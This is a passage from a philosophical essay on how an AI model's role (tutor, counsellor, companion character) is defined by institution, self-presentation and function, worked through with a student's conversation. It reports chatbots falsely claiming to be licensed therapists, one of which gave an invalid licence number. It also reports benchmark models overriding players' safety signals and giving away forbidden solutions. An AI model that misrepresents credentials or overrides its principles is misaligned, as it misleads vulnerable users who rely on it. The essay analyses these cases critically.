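The provider in that example benefits from where it draws the boundary. The institutional criterion is more open to this abuse than the other criteria, because its main evidence is the institution's own description. A university might define its tutor's position so narrowly that nothing a distressed student writes counts as the university's concern.

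Moreau's example of the officer is the best answer. Even if the army deleted the sentence about protecting soldiers from its manual, she would still have that duty as long as she kept her power and the soldiers had to obey. An institution makes a position partly by what it writes and partly by what it does to people, and only the written part is easy to change. For the university, we should look at whether students have to use the tutor, what it can see of their records, and whether a human tutor is still available. A university that has replaced its evening tutors with a model has made its students depend on the model, even if the description doesn't say so.

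Institutions also rarely have final authority over how their own positions are defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls governments "meta-institutions" because they organise other institutions. The AI Act treats a provider's advertising, as well as its manual, as evidence of a system's purpose, so a company can't safely promise one thing to customers and another to regulators. The 2026 amendments add a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. Under this ban, a system can be unlawful even if its provider never intended that use, if its design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks adequate safeguards.

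The drawback of this answer is that the institution's rules are no longer enough to identify the model's role. When we correct the university's description by looking at power and dependence, we are using evidence about the relationship between the model and the student. The institution still matters because it created the dependence.

### Several positions in one institution

A university can appoint the same person as lecturer, admissions officer and warden of a hall of residence. If these positions have separate rules, the criterion treats them as three roles, since it counts positions and not employers. A practical test is whether the university could take away one position and leave the rest. It could relieve her of admissions work without ending her lectureship, so these are two roles. The test gives odd results for smaller pieces of work. The university could also relieve her of marking,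 but few people would call marking a separate role.

Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that an institution's categories can look odd to outsiders because they are made to regulate things, and may describe them poorly even when they regulate well. Cricket's authorities, for example, count an arm bent by 15 degrees as straight so that bowlers may bend their arms slightly. The title "king" covers both a ceremonial monarch and one who rules by decree, but not a dictator who inherited his power.

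They illustrate the point with an invented village that gives medals to "firecasters", people who throw a burning torch into a lake and put it out. Some players kick others who are about to throw, and the village wants the victims to get medals too. It can redefine "firecaster" to include anyone kicked before throwing, or keep the definition and add a rule that gives those people medals too. The same people get medals either way.

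The university has the same choice about its tutor. It can define tutoring to include responding to a distressed student, define tutoring as help with course material and add a duty to respond to distress, or create a second position, "wellbeing contact", and give it to the same model. The model might have the same duties under all three options, but a strict count would give one role under each of the first two and two roles under the third.

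Smit and Buekens conclude that social scientists should feel free to ignore institutional categories, with some exceptions, such as when we want to know the effects of the classification itself. This exception covers a student who asks which duties the university has given its tutor, so the university's categories are the right ones for her question. If two ways of drafting the rules assign the same duties, it doesn't matter that they list different numbers of roles. But if the wellbeing contact had to keep secrets that the tutor could share, it would be a real second role, and the student would need to know when she was talking to it. If she asks what kind of help she received, however, the university's categories may mislead her.

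### The student's conversation at the university and in the app

Turns 1 and 2, on the titration, are plainly within the university's instruction to help students with course material. Turn 3 is not about course material, so the sympathetic reply falls outside the model's assigned tasks. Like the professor in the burning library, the model is still in its original role when it does this. The reply doesn't start another role, because the university has created no second position for the model.

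The model should still give this reply, because anyone who reads that a person has not slept and feels hopeless should respond humanely, whatever their job. The university also offers students the model as a tutor in the evening, when its offices are probably closed, so a tired student is likely to write to the model first. The university therefore has its own reason to ensure that the tutor responds well and knows where to send the student. If the university employs counsellors, the tutor should mention them, since helping with a continuing problem is their job rather than the tutor's.

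Suppose the model then counsels her every night for six weeks. Under the strict version of the criterion, it remains a tutor exceeding its authority. This classification helps an auditor see that something has gone wrong, but it is an incomplete description of six weeks of counselling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an institution's formal tasks and rules from its informal culture, which allows a more accurate classification. If staff know that the tutor counsels students, tell new students to try it and leave it running, they have created a counselling position in practice without writing it down.

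Turn 4 is a clearer departure than turn 3. The student asks whether to withdraw from the course, and universities usually have advisers who know the deadlines and the effect on fees. The function criterion, applied coarsely, showed no change here, but by institutional setting the model is moving into work that belongs to someone else's position. It can help her think about the choice, but it has no authority to tell her what the university will allow. Drafting the email in turn 5 also goes beyond course material, but it doesn't take over anyone else's position. Under contextual integrity, what she told the tutor about feeling hopeless should not go into a message to her lecturer unless she wants it there.

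The consumer app has little institutional setting that could define a role. The provider offers an AI assistant for whatever the user needs, under terms of service that most users probably don't read, and the model has no colleagues whose jobs limit its own. All six turns, from the titration to the message the next evening, fit the provider's description, so by this criterion the model has one role throughout. It would have had the same role if she had asked for a cake recipe or help with a divorce.

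A defender can say that this is the correct result. The university has given its model a definite place among other positions and the consumer company has not, so we should expect the app's model to have fewer role-based duties. General duties still apply, such as honesty and care for someone in distress, and the provider is still bound by its promises and the law. Some providers also publish documents about how their assistant should behave, so the position is better defined than the advertising suggests.

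The reply explains why the criterion yields only one role, but it doesn't help the model much in turn 3. The model has no tutor's position to stay within and no counsellor nearby, so it has to judge for itself how much support to offer and when to suggest another person. The role of "assistant for whatever the user needs" is consistent with almost any answer.

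## Roles distinguished by how the agent presents itself

The consumer app gives its model almost no position, but a student who opens it can still tell an "AI assistant" from a "Course tutor" or a character called Robin. These are three roles by the self-presentation criterion, because each version presents the model differently. The student can apply the criterion before the model has done any work, and an auditor can apply it later from screenshots.

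Presentation can mean an explicit claim or title, such as "licensed psychologist". It can also mean a manner, including a name, a portrait and a life story like Robin's, or the impression the user forms. These often don't match. A chatbot can talk like a kindly family doctor without claiming to be one, and a lonely user can come to see a plainly labelled assistant as a friend.

The model and the auditor can't see the user's own impression, so we can use the impression a reasonable person would form from the same screen and words. This takes some judgement, since a chemistry student and a ten-year-old may reasonably infer different things from Robin's life story, but two judges can at least argue about it from shared evidence. Manner is easy to see but changes all the time, and if every change made a new role, a tutor would change roles by telling a joke.

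### Performing a role

Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) describes ordinary conduct as a performance in which people manage the impressions they make. Goffman distinguished the expressions a person gives, mainly in words, from those the person "gives off". In the Shetland Islands, where he did fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen politely to a visitor's praise of her cooking while watching how eagerly he ate.

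Goffman also thought that someone who presents himself as a certain kind of person makes a moral claim. He asks others to treat him as that kind of person, and they are entitled to expect that he is one.

His later essay "Role Distance" (1961) is about people who perform a role while showing that they are not absorbed in it. A small child may ride a merry-go-round horse with complete seriousness, while an older boy lets go of the pole to show that he is more than a rider. Surgeons who joke during operations are still acting as surgeons, and their jokes may help by keeping the team calm. Manner can therefore vary a good deal within one role, so being chatty does not by itself make a tutor a friend.

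### Claims that people rely on

A passenger collapses on a flight, and a man calls out that he is a doctor. A nurse who was about to get up stays in her seat. The man has done nothing medical yet, but he now has a duty to either help or quickly say that he can't, because his claim kept the nurse from helping.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a principle that explains this. If I intentionally or carelessly lead you to expect that I will do something, and I have good reason to think you will lose a lot if I don't, I must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. I might do what you expect, warn you in time, or compensate you.

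Suppose the man on the plane is lying. He is in a doctor's role by the presentation criterion, since he presented himself as a doctor. But his claim doesn't give him a doctor's permission to cut into the passenger's throat. His most urgent duty is to admit that he isn't a doctor, which no real doctor has a duty to do. A false claim to a role can therefore create duties without putting the speaker in that role.

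He may still have some duties of the role he claimed. If the passenger's wife quietly tells him what drugs her husband takes, he should keep that from the rest of the cabin. Thubron describes a similar AI case in *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint*. Consumer groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where people create and talk to characters, and on Meta's AI Studio. According to the complaint, the chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed therapists and promised confidentiality, while the companies' terms let them use what people typed for training and advertising. A company can keep conversations confidential without a therapist's licence, so the false claim to have one doesn't excuse breaking the promise.

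### A protected title

The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes *title protection* as reserving certain words and titles for people who have demonstrated their competence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extended this protection to AI. State law already barred unqualified people from using terms that imply a healthcare licence. Licensing boards can now enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality", which includes the chatbot's replies. The law also bans terms that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

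The California law, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts how a chatbot describes itself, whereas the Illinois law on therapy restricts the work itself. If two chatbots gave a user identical advice about depression, only the one that called itself a licensed psychologist would break the California law. A protected title therefore helps to judge what a chatbot claims to be, but does little to distinguish the work it does. It also can't separate two roles that a model might legitimately fill, because no AI model can hold the licence.

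The California Board of Psychology, which enforces the licensing law, advises that an AI system engages in unlicensed practice if it presents itself as a licensed person or uses a protected title. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect people who rely on a title, since they may confide in the supposed psychologist, or put off seeing a real one, before receiving any advice.

Companies often answer that they display disclaimers. *AB 489* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a Character.AI character called "Therapist" that opened conversations by claiming to be a licensed counsellor. It also quotes the California Psychological Association's complaint about a similar chatbot, which had a small notice at the bottom of the screen telling users to treat everything it said as fiction.

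A disclaimer can legitimately change what people expect. Swimmers can read a "No lifeguard on duty" sign before they get in and learn that they need to look after themselves. But the sign is much less effective if someone with a whistle is sitting in the lifeguard's chair underneath it, because swimmers then get conflicting messages. The owner is responsible for both messages.

Only a licensing board can bring a case under AB 489. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* contrasts this with SB 243, another California law, which lets a successful plaintiff recover at least $1,000 per violation. In 2026 the most prominent action over an AI system's claim to a medical licence came from Pennsylvania, under an older statute on medical practice. Title protection doesn't cover a chatbot that gives treatment advice without using a title, though plaintiffs may try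 other claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

### Brokers and investment advisers

US securities regulation distinguishes brokers from investment advisers by title and by a test of conduct. Brokers carry out trades for customers, and advisers are paid for investment advice, but brokers also recommend what to buy. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 therefore excludes a broker from its definition of an adviser if her advice is "solely incidental" to her business as a broker and she receives no special compensation for it.

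In 2019 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission interpreted this to mean advice that is connected with and reasonably related to the broker's main business of carrying out trades. A broker with unlimited discretion to trade in a customer's account fails this test, regardless of her job title.

The distinction affects what each owes the customer. An adviser is a fiduciary, so she must serve the client's interests throughout their relationship. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Commission adopted in 2019, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when she makes a recommendation, but she generally has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards. If a broker and an adviser recommend the same fund, the customer can't tell from the recommendation which of them has a continuing duty.

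A broker's title helps a customer find out which role the broker is filling. The regulation requires a broker to disclose the capacity in which she is acting. The Commission said that a broker presumptively violates this requirement if she calls herself an "adviser" or "advisor" without being registered or supervised as one, though there are exceptions, such as for brokers who also act as municipal advisors. Her conduct and registration determine her role, so a broker who misuses the title misdescribes her role but doesn't become an investment adviser.

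This arrangement answers the objection that presentation is easy to change. If titles alone separated the roles, a firm could shed the fiduciary duty by changing its employees' titles. The Commission's presumption also covers only one word, in either spelling, so a broker who calls herself a "wealth manager" is outside it, even though some customers will hear much the same promise. An AI company could similarly replace "therapist" with "wellness guide" quickly, without changing any of the model's replies. The title is useful for telling people which duties to expect, as long as something harder to change determines whether it is accurate.

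People registered as both broker and adviser may serve the same customer in both capacities, but they have to make clear which one they are acting in. A general-purpose model is in a similar position, although its roles are not formally registered.

### What users call their companions

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the roles AI companions play for their users. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 reported interactions in which a person expressed a need and the companion responded.

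The same model then looked for metaphors. When one user described "Leo as my bestie", it scored how far the phrase departed from the literal meaning of bestie, a close human friend. For moderate and strong metaphors, it completed the sentence "AI is like [role] because [reason]". It assigned each interaction only the most salient role. A program grouped the interactions into 18 clusters by the similarity of the stated reasons, and the researchers merged these by hand into ten roles.

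Friend accounted for 36 per cent of interactions, romantic partner for 31 per cent, coach for 13 per cent and therapist for 5 per cent. The other roles were guardian, artist, twin, soulmate, philosopher and caretaker.

A language model assigned these roles based on users' descriptions, so they are evidence of users' impressions, not of how the companions presented themselves. Often the user hadn't named a role. One user wrote that ChatGPT had set him a small "mission" so that he would feel he had accomplished something, and the labelling model chose "therapist", though "coach" would have fitted at least as well. Human reviewers judged the assigned roles appropriate in most cases, with an accuracy of 0.94, but accepting a suggested role is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

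Clustering by reasons also makes the roles depend partly on function, because the reasons describe what the companion did. The resulting boundaries are not always sharp. Romance featured in 30 per cent of interactions with romantic partners and 34 per cent of those with soulmates, a small difference for two separate roles.

The percentages are weak evidence about AI users in general, because the researchers found their communities by searching for terms that included "AI boyfriend", "AI girlfriend" and "virtual partner", and one community devoted to Replika supplied 62 per cent of the posts. The study does show that people readily describe AI companions in terms of human roles. But it allowed only one role per interaction, so it can't show whether people experience a companion as friend and coach at once.

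### Keeping to an announced role

A role's title may also fail to match what the model does. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested this for five roles: tutor, financial advisor, job interviewer, villain in a game, and an agent doing office work on the web. The system prompt gave four principles for each role. The tutor, for example, had to guide students without giving them the complete solution. Three models played each role in conversations with simulated users whose goals conflicted with the principles, and another model judged every reply.

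Qwen3-32B clearly breached the tutor's rule about complete solutions in 83.6 per cent of conversations. As a job interviewer, it clearly breached the principle of structured assessment in 81.1 per cent. The judging model agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (76.1 versus 77.0 per cent).

These figures are not error rates for ordinary use, because the simulated students wanted what a tutor should withhold, and a conversation counted as a breach if any reply broke the rule. With eight replies per conversation, a model that gave away the solution in a random fifth of its replies would breach the rule in about 83 per cent of conversations. The models were also far from the strongest available in 2026. Still, the instruction "You are a tutor" stayed in place throughout, so an auditor who relied on that title would have missed all of these failures.

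The tutor's principles cover manner as well as work. Ghate and colleagues allow a sentence or two of sympathy before the tutor returns to the lesson, and they count sustained conversation in the style of a friend as a clear breach. They restrict tone because a student who comes to see her tutor as a friend may expect things that a tutor doesn't provide. This is a good reason, but the problem is the false expectation, and a warm tutor who is plain about what she can offer doesn't create one.

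### Playing a doctor and claiming to be one

The villain's role is unusual because it contains a second role. The character should threaten the player, but the model should stop if the player gives an agreed safety signal. Gemma4-31B-it overrode safety signals in 62 per cent of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 58 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead broke character in 73 per cent of conversations.

A model that plays a villain in a game must still respect the player's safety signal. The villain would have no reason to, but the model has this duty as the player's partner in the game, much as an actor who plays a strangler must let go when his colleague really can't breathe. If we judged by manner alone, we would identify the model's role as villain instead of partner. A model can therefore portray a character without taking on the character's duties or permissions, while it keeps its own duties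 to the person it is playing with.

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1975 that a writer of fiction pretends to make assertions, and that conventions shared with the reader suspend the usual commitment to their truth. The writer isn't lying, because the writer doesn't mean to deceive anyone. When a model plays a surgeon in a user's hospital drama and the surgeon mentions her twenty years of experience, the same conventions apply, because nobody is relying on that experience for a real operation.

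Character.AI's "Emilie" is a hard case for those conventions. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a state court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. According to TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He described symptoms of depression, and Emilie offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, Emilie gave him an invalid licence number. These are the state's allegations. According to Entrepreneur's *A Chatbot Claimed to Be a Licensed Psychiatrist*, the company says it has "robust disclaimers" that remind users the characters aren't real people.

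The company's position deserves some weight, because the platform offers storytelling and many of Emilie's 45,500 recorded interactions may have been play. A psychiatrist in a story would naturally say that she has a licence. But the investigator presented himself as a person with symptoms and asked about the state he was in. The answer could lead someone in that position not to look for a doctor. Pennsylvania's statute lets a court stop unlawful practice without proof that any individual was injured.

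When an AI says "I am licensed in Pennsylvania", it makes a false claim if the user would reasonably take the sentence as information about the help she is getting. Otherwise the sentence is a line in a story. California's ban on implying that a human professional is involved seems to follow this distinction, since it concerns care or advice "being offered" through the system, and a surgeon in a hospital drama gives the user no care or advice.

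A model often can't be sure whether a user is playing or wants real medical advice, but it can look for signs such as real symptoms, a real place, or a plan to act on the answer. When these appear, it should step out of the story and say that it is an AI model without a medical licence. If the user was only playing, this briefly breaks her immersion, which is a small harm compared with a sick person relying on an invented doctor.

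### Robin and the student

The companion app presents the model as Robin in all six turns, so by this criterion it has one role. It keeps that role when it explains the titration, although at the university that would be a tutor's work. Robin has claimed no expertise in chemistry, so the student has less reason to trust the explanation than she would if the screen showed "Course tutor". Robin still has to get the two volumes right, as does anyone who explains a titration.

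Presentation matters more in turn 3, when she says that she feels hopeless. The company designed and marketed Robin in a way that invited her to confide in it. Robin hasn't claimed to be a therapist, and being sympathetic doesn't give it a therapist's role. If it told her that it was trained to treat depression, it still wouldn't be a therapist, but she might put off seeing one.

Robin's life story is harmless as long as the student treats it as fiction. But suppose she is deciding whether to withdraw from her course, and in turn 4 she asks whether Robin ever thought of leaving university. If Robin describes a bad first year that turned out well in the end, she may take this as the real experience of somebody who faced the same decision. Robin should tell her that it has no such experience before she uses the story as evidence.

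The next evening, when she says that Robin is the only one she talks to, she is describing her own life, not role-playing. If Robin replied that it had missed her all day, it would be answering a true statement with an invented one. Robin can keep its name and warm tone while telling her that it is an AI character. The company also could not escape the reliance it has invited by renaming the character "Study Buddy" overnight. The criterion would count this as a new role, but the student would have written the same message for the same reason.

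## When a change of task is a change of role

In the first five turns of the student's conversation, the model explains, corrects, sympathises, advises and drafts. It may do all this in one broad role, such as assistant. It may switch roles, from tutor to counsellor in turn 3 and back to tutor in turn 4. Or it may keep a primary role, such as tutor, and add limited secondary roles when she needs them. The choice affects what she can expect. For example, a counsellor would keep what she says in turn 3 private, while a kind tutor might mention it to a colleague.

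### One assistant for many tasks

People often hold roles that include many different tasks. In one morning, a family doctor may treat a rash, examine a sore knee and talk with a grieving widower. She owes all three patients the same confidentiality and follow-up, and people regard her as doing the same job throughout.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant for general-purpose models. They also consider a simpler alternative, in which developers give a model a different standard for each context and the user switches between standards by choosing a mode or writing a system prompt. They think this may be adequate for systems of limited scope, but object that it only combines the answers to several narrow problems.

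In turn 4, the student asks whether to withdraw from her course. She swapped two volumes in a titration, which is no reason to give up a degree, but she also hasn't slept and feels hopeless, which may be a reason to put off any large decision. She needs help that takes both into account. A single assistant can give it, whereas stitching together a chemistry mode and a counselling mode would not, because each mode would consider only one of them.

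Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four marks of a good assistant, though they think society will have to settle the standard collectively:

- It doesn't presume to know what a person wants, or assume that her preferences in one context hold in another.
- It recognises that some options are hard to compare. It helps her make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which is best.
- It respects her values, which can take priority over her immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them.
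- It respects other people. It may try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm in anger, and may refuse to harm others directly.

These marks are useful in several turns. In turn 4, the model should set out the considerations without telling her whether she belongs on the course. In turn 5, it should write an email that helps her without misleading her lecturer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also starts from a general role. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and includes the test of what an exemplary professional would do in Claude's position. Anthropic wrote the document for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. This resembles Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' division between general and narrow systems.

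We can often apply a professional standard without specifying a profession. Good teachers, nurses and accountants all admit their mistakes and stay within their competence. But they don't all follow the same rules about confidentiality, so when the student says that she feels hopeless, we may need to know which profession to imagine.

### What "assistant" adds in turn 3

The ideal of a good assistant does help a little in turn 3. The student had just wanted to know exactly what she got wrong in her arithmetic, but a good assistant wouldn't assume that she now wants her feelings corrected as briskly. It also wouldn't push her back to chemistry just because that's what she came for.

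A tutor and a mental health screener would differ on whether to ask her if she has thought of harming herself, whether to bring the subject up tomorrow if she doesn't, and how long to go on before suggesting that she talk to someone else. Either could be a good assistant by all four marks.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, "across one or more domains", in line with the user's expectations. It lists tutors, relationship counsellors and companions among the things developers are trying to build, and says an assistant should follow principles appropriate to its domain. On this account, calling a model an assistant identifies whom it works for, while the domain determines much of what it should do. So in turn 3 the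 model has to draw on narrower roles.

A defender of the one-role account can reply that one role can borrow from another without becoming it. The family doctor doesn't become a dermatologist when she borrows from dermatology to look at a rash. Likewise, the assistant's role could include a duty to respond as a careful listener would when someone is distressed.

This is a fair reply, but it applies too widely, because we can rewrite any series of roles as one role with conditions. For example, if a woman is both a lecturer and the warden of a hall of residence, we could call her a "university officer" who must follow one set of rules in class and another in the hall. Her duties wouldn't change, so we can't tell from the number of titles whether she has one role or two.

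A more useful question is which duties end with the task. Once the student has a correct explanation of the titration, the model has nothing more to do. But a doctor who takes on a patient has to follow up on the test results next week. If a new task brings lasting duties or permissions that the current role doesn't include, calling it one more task leaves out something the student needs to know.

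### Primary and secondary roles

Earp and colleagues suggested that a tutoring system could offer limited emotional support without becoming a friend. We might call tutoring the primary role and support a secondary role that tutoring limits. The model can then respond to the student's distress and return to her coursework without breaching its assignment.

This description is better than saying that the model leaves a role whenever its work changes. If each broad line of work were a separate role, the model would change roles three times in five turns. Human counsellors also change what they are doing between most consecutive exchanges, but their duties to their clients stay the same. And if the model had to announce each change, it would start its reply to a student who feels hopeless by talking about its own job.

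But the term "secondary role" is easily misapplied to ordinary decency. A teacher who puts a plaster on a pupil's knee isn't the school's first-aider, who has to keep her training up to date and record injuries, and to whom colleagues send hurt children. Similarly, a tutor who spends two minutes consoling a student is doing what good tutors do. Emotional support becomes a second role only when it has lasting duties or permissions of its own. The limited support in Earp and colleagues' example therefore probably belongs to the tutor's role.

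When an AI has two roles, the limits of each matter most when the roles conflict. Earp and colleagues note that human teachers sometimes override a student's immediate wishes for her long-term good, and they ask whether an AI tutor should do the same. One answer they offer is to let competent users authorise this in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. For example, a student could ask the tutor at the start of term to end every session at midnight, even if she later asks to continue. This would give the tutor a new power to end a session against her wishes, within limits she set while well rested.

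### Telling the person

*ComBodied Agents* requires role transitions to be explicit. It also ties memory to relationships, so what someone says in an intimate setting shouldn't automatically be available in a professional one. When the AI announces a change of role, it could therefore tell the student what will happen to her words as well as what help she will get. But the proposal has no rule for deciding when a transition has occurred.

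*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) looks at how users react when a chatbot changes course. It reports on a two-day workshop in a large city on the US West Coast with 13 people aged 18 to 24 who identified as Asian, Black, or Hispanic or Latino. All of them used chatbots at least weekly, and nine used them for mental health at least monthly. The participants had two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT, discussed the results and sketched the features they wanted.

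Participants struggled to form a stable understanding of the chatbot's role because its replies shifted between clinical and non-clinical support. When one man asked for help with grief, ChatGPT listed techniques based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which implied professional expertise. Several turns later, it switched to crisis resources and referrals. Participants called this an "accountability gap", since by then a user may have disclosed something very private. They wanted the chatbot to state its limits at the start, but they didn't want it to have only one role. Some imagined a system containing several therapists with different cultural backgrounds, though they rejected the idea of a chatbot as friend or family.

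The workshop was small, and Jeon and colleagues don't claim that it represents young adults of colour in general. The facilitators' prompts and examples may have influenced the discussions. They also had participants use temporary chats, which gave ChatGPT little access to earlier conversations, and spend one of the two conversations finding out when the chatbot would push back. So the study is good evidence that abrupt changes can confuse people, but it can't show how often such changes happen in ordinary use, and it didn't compare ChatGPT with a chatbot that announced its role.

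Announcements may not be enough. Some participants said they would get around a refusal by rewording the request or starting a new conversation. Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should provide some care to people who can't get it elsewhere or should send them to a human as soon as possible. Jeon and colleagues recommend that a system state its limits before the user discloses anything sensitive, and then behave consistently.

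Chatbots often don't state their role even at the start of a conversation. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between users and 35 chatbots configured by teachers in higher education. In 33.4 per cent of them the chatbot failed to set out its role and what the user could expect, and in 16.6 per cent it overstepped the teacher's limits. Five chatbots account for more than half of the conversations, so a few designs strongly affect these figures.

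Liu and colleagues then had 200 college students in the United States play the intended users of ten of the chatbots. Half the students used a version that was given extra instructions before each reply and began by introducing itself. Missing introductions fell from 6.9 to 0.9 per cent of conversations, and breaches of the teacher's limits fell from 12.1 to 5.0 per cent. The extra instructions included one about respecting those limits, so the introduction may not have contributed to the drop in breaches. Developers can evidently get a chatbot to announce its role, but the study didn't test whether the students understood that role any better.

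### A rule for transitions

The difference between tasks and lasting duties suggests a rule. A model changes role when it acquires duties or permissions towards the person that its present role doesn't contain and that outlast the task in hand. There are two triggers:

1. *An undertaking.* The model offers or agrees to do something lasting, such as talking about her mood every evening. One such offer is enough if she accepts it.
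2. *A pattern.* The model says nothing about a new role but repeatedly acts in one, until the student can reasonably rely on it to continue.

A single stray turn meets neither condition. The sympathy in turn 3 gives the student a reason to expect decency, but no reason to expect an appointment. Treating each stray turn as a change of role would also produce many false alarms. Suppose software labels each turn as tutoring or counselling and gets one in ten wrong. In a conversation of twenty turns that is tutoring throughout, it has an 88 per cent chance of reporting counselling at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it had to report counselling three times in a row before anyone counted a change, the chance of a false alarm would fall to under 2 per cent. (This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a phrase that confuses the software once may confuse it again.)

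But the model shouldn't wait three turns to respond to danger. If the student says that she plans to hurt herself, the model has to respond at once, whatever its role. Urgent duties like this don't depend on a change of role, so we can still wait before declaring one.

The threshold for leaving a role should often differ from the threshold for entering it. A doctor can become responsible for a patient in one appointment, but she should end that responsibility by giving him notice and time to find someone else, not by missing the next appointment. If the model has talked with the student about her mood every evening for a month, one evening spent only on chemistry doesn't end the arrangement. The student can end it just by saying so, because the duties aren't hers.

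A model should also take on a role's duties more readily than its permissions. After two evenings of talk about her mood, the student may reasonably expect the model to ask how she is on the third. But it should get her agreement before it asks about her childhood, as a counsellor might, and it should stop as soon as she objects. ChatGPT did roughly the opposite with the grieving man. It began to sound like a therapist without saying whether it was one, then withdrew abruptly after he had started to rely on it.

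Because of these thresholds, a model can send a student the same message in one role in March and in another in April. This is consistent with the logic of "same role", because the student's history can affect which type of role the model occupies for her, though not whether tutor and counsellor are the same type.

In the university case, the model does ordinary tutoring in turns 1 and 2, and it stays in that role in the later turns unless it does more than the case describes.

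| Turn | Still a tutor | A change of role |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Feeling hopeless | Sympathises and asks how long this has gone on | Offers regular talks about her mood |
| 4. Whether to withdraw | Goes through the considerations | Offers to handle her withdrawal with the university |
| 5. Email to lecturer | Drafts it for her to send | Sends it and negotiates an extension for her |
| 6. "The only one" | Responds warmly and asks who else she could talk to | Promises to be there every evening |

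The change in turn 5 would make the model her representative. It would deal with the lecturer over several days, and she would depend on it to report his answers accurately and not to agree to a deadline she can't meet.

In the consumer app, the provider's description is broad enough to allow any of these things. But the model would owe her nightly talks only if it offered them and she accepted, and that would change its role. Robin, in the companion app, is already someone to talk to, so talking every evening wouldn't change its role. Robin would take on a second role if it promised to coach her in chemistry until the exam.

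Turn 6 needs the most care because she has now confided in the model on two evenings. Two evenings are not much of a pattern, but this is a good moment for the model to say plainly what it can offer. Whatever it announced at the start is now a day old. Such gaps are common. In Liu and colleagues' data, users resumed 12.4 per cent of conversations after more than half an hour.

### When no single turn marks the change

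Suppose the university's tutor gives the student half an hour every evening. She talks about her own life for one minute on the first evening, two on the second, and so on until the thirtieth, when they do no chemistry at all. The first session is tutoring and the thirtieth isn't. Yet it seems absurd that one extra minute could change the model's role. If one minute never makes a difference, the model must still be tutoring her on the thirtieth evening.

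Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. Timothy Williamson holds that words like "heap" have sharp boundaries that we can't know. Others hold that there is no fact to know in the middle cases. Neither view gives much help to an auditor looking at the fourteenth evening, since she can't find the exact boundary even if one exists.

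She can still avoid comparing each evening only with the one before, the mistake that makes the paradox dangerous in practice. A model that made it would approve every step and never notice how far its role had changed. It should compare each session with the role that the student and the university agreed to at the start.

A boundary can be vague without being arbitrary. Day doesn't turn into night at an exact moment, but there are good reasons to call noon day and midnight night. The rule that gave a model a new role every hour set exact boundaries, but they were arbitrary.

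Sometimes we need an exact line anyway. A law may require drivers to use headlights from half an hour after sunset. Night doesn't begin at exactly that moment, but drivers need a time they can all follow, and it makes sense to set it before the road is dangerously dark. The university could likewise decide that after three evenings with more than ten minutes of personal talk, the tutor must remind the student what it is and tell her who else can help. Eight or twelve minutes might work as well, but half a minute would make the reminder a nuisance, and thirty minutes would make it useless.

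A single threshold can make the model change roles repeatedly when conduct stays close to it. If more than fifteen minutes of personal talk made the model a supporter, sessions with 14, 16, 14 and 16 minutes would change its role every night after the first. The university could instead have the model enter the role above fifteen minutes and begin an orderly exit only after several evenings below five. The model would then enter the role on the second evening and stay in it. Thermostats likewise use two temperatures to keep the boiler from repeatedly switching on and off.

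A role can also change gradually while the model's behavior stays the same. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may begin to defer to an AI system that is consistently competent, even if nobody has given it authority. After a month of correct chemistry answers, the student may take the model's views about leaving university as a verdict. Its reply in turn 4 could be identical to what it would have told her on the first evening. An auditor would have to read her messages as well as the model's to see that she had begun to treat a list of considerations as an instruction.

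## Where the criteria disagree, and how they might be combined

In the first five turns of the student's conversation at the university, the model has one role by three of the four criteria, but three roles by the function criterion. If all four criteria express the same idea, someone must have misapplied one of them, but if they are independent, we have to choose one or find a way to combine them.

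### Changing one feature at a time

To show that the criteria are independent, we need a pair of cases for each one that differ only in the feature it uses.

- *Function.* On Monday the university's model explains a titration to a student, and on Tuesday it drafts an email for her. It has the same position and title on both days, and the same standing duties to her. Only the work differs.
- *Relationship.* Two users of the companion app have the same conversation with Robin, and Robin offers each of them a talk every night until her exams are over. One says yes and the other says no. Robin has done the same work for both, in the same app and under the same name, but it owes only one of them a conversation tomorrow.
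- *Setting.* Two universities buy the same tutoring service and give it identical instructions and an identical screen. Their students can expect the same things from it, but the two positions belong to different institutions.
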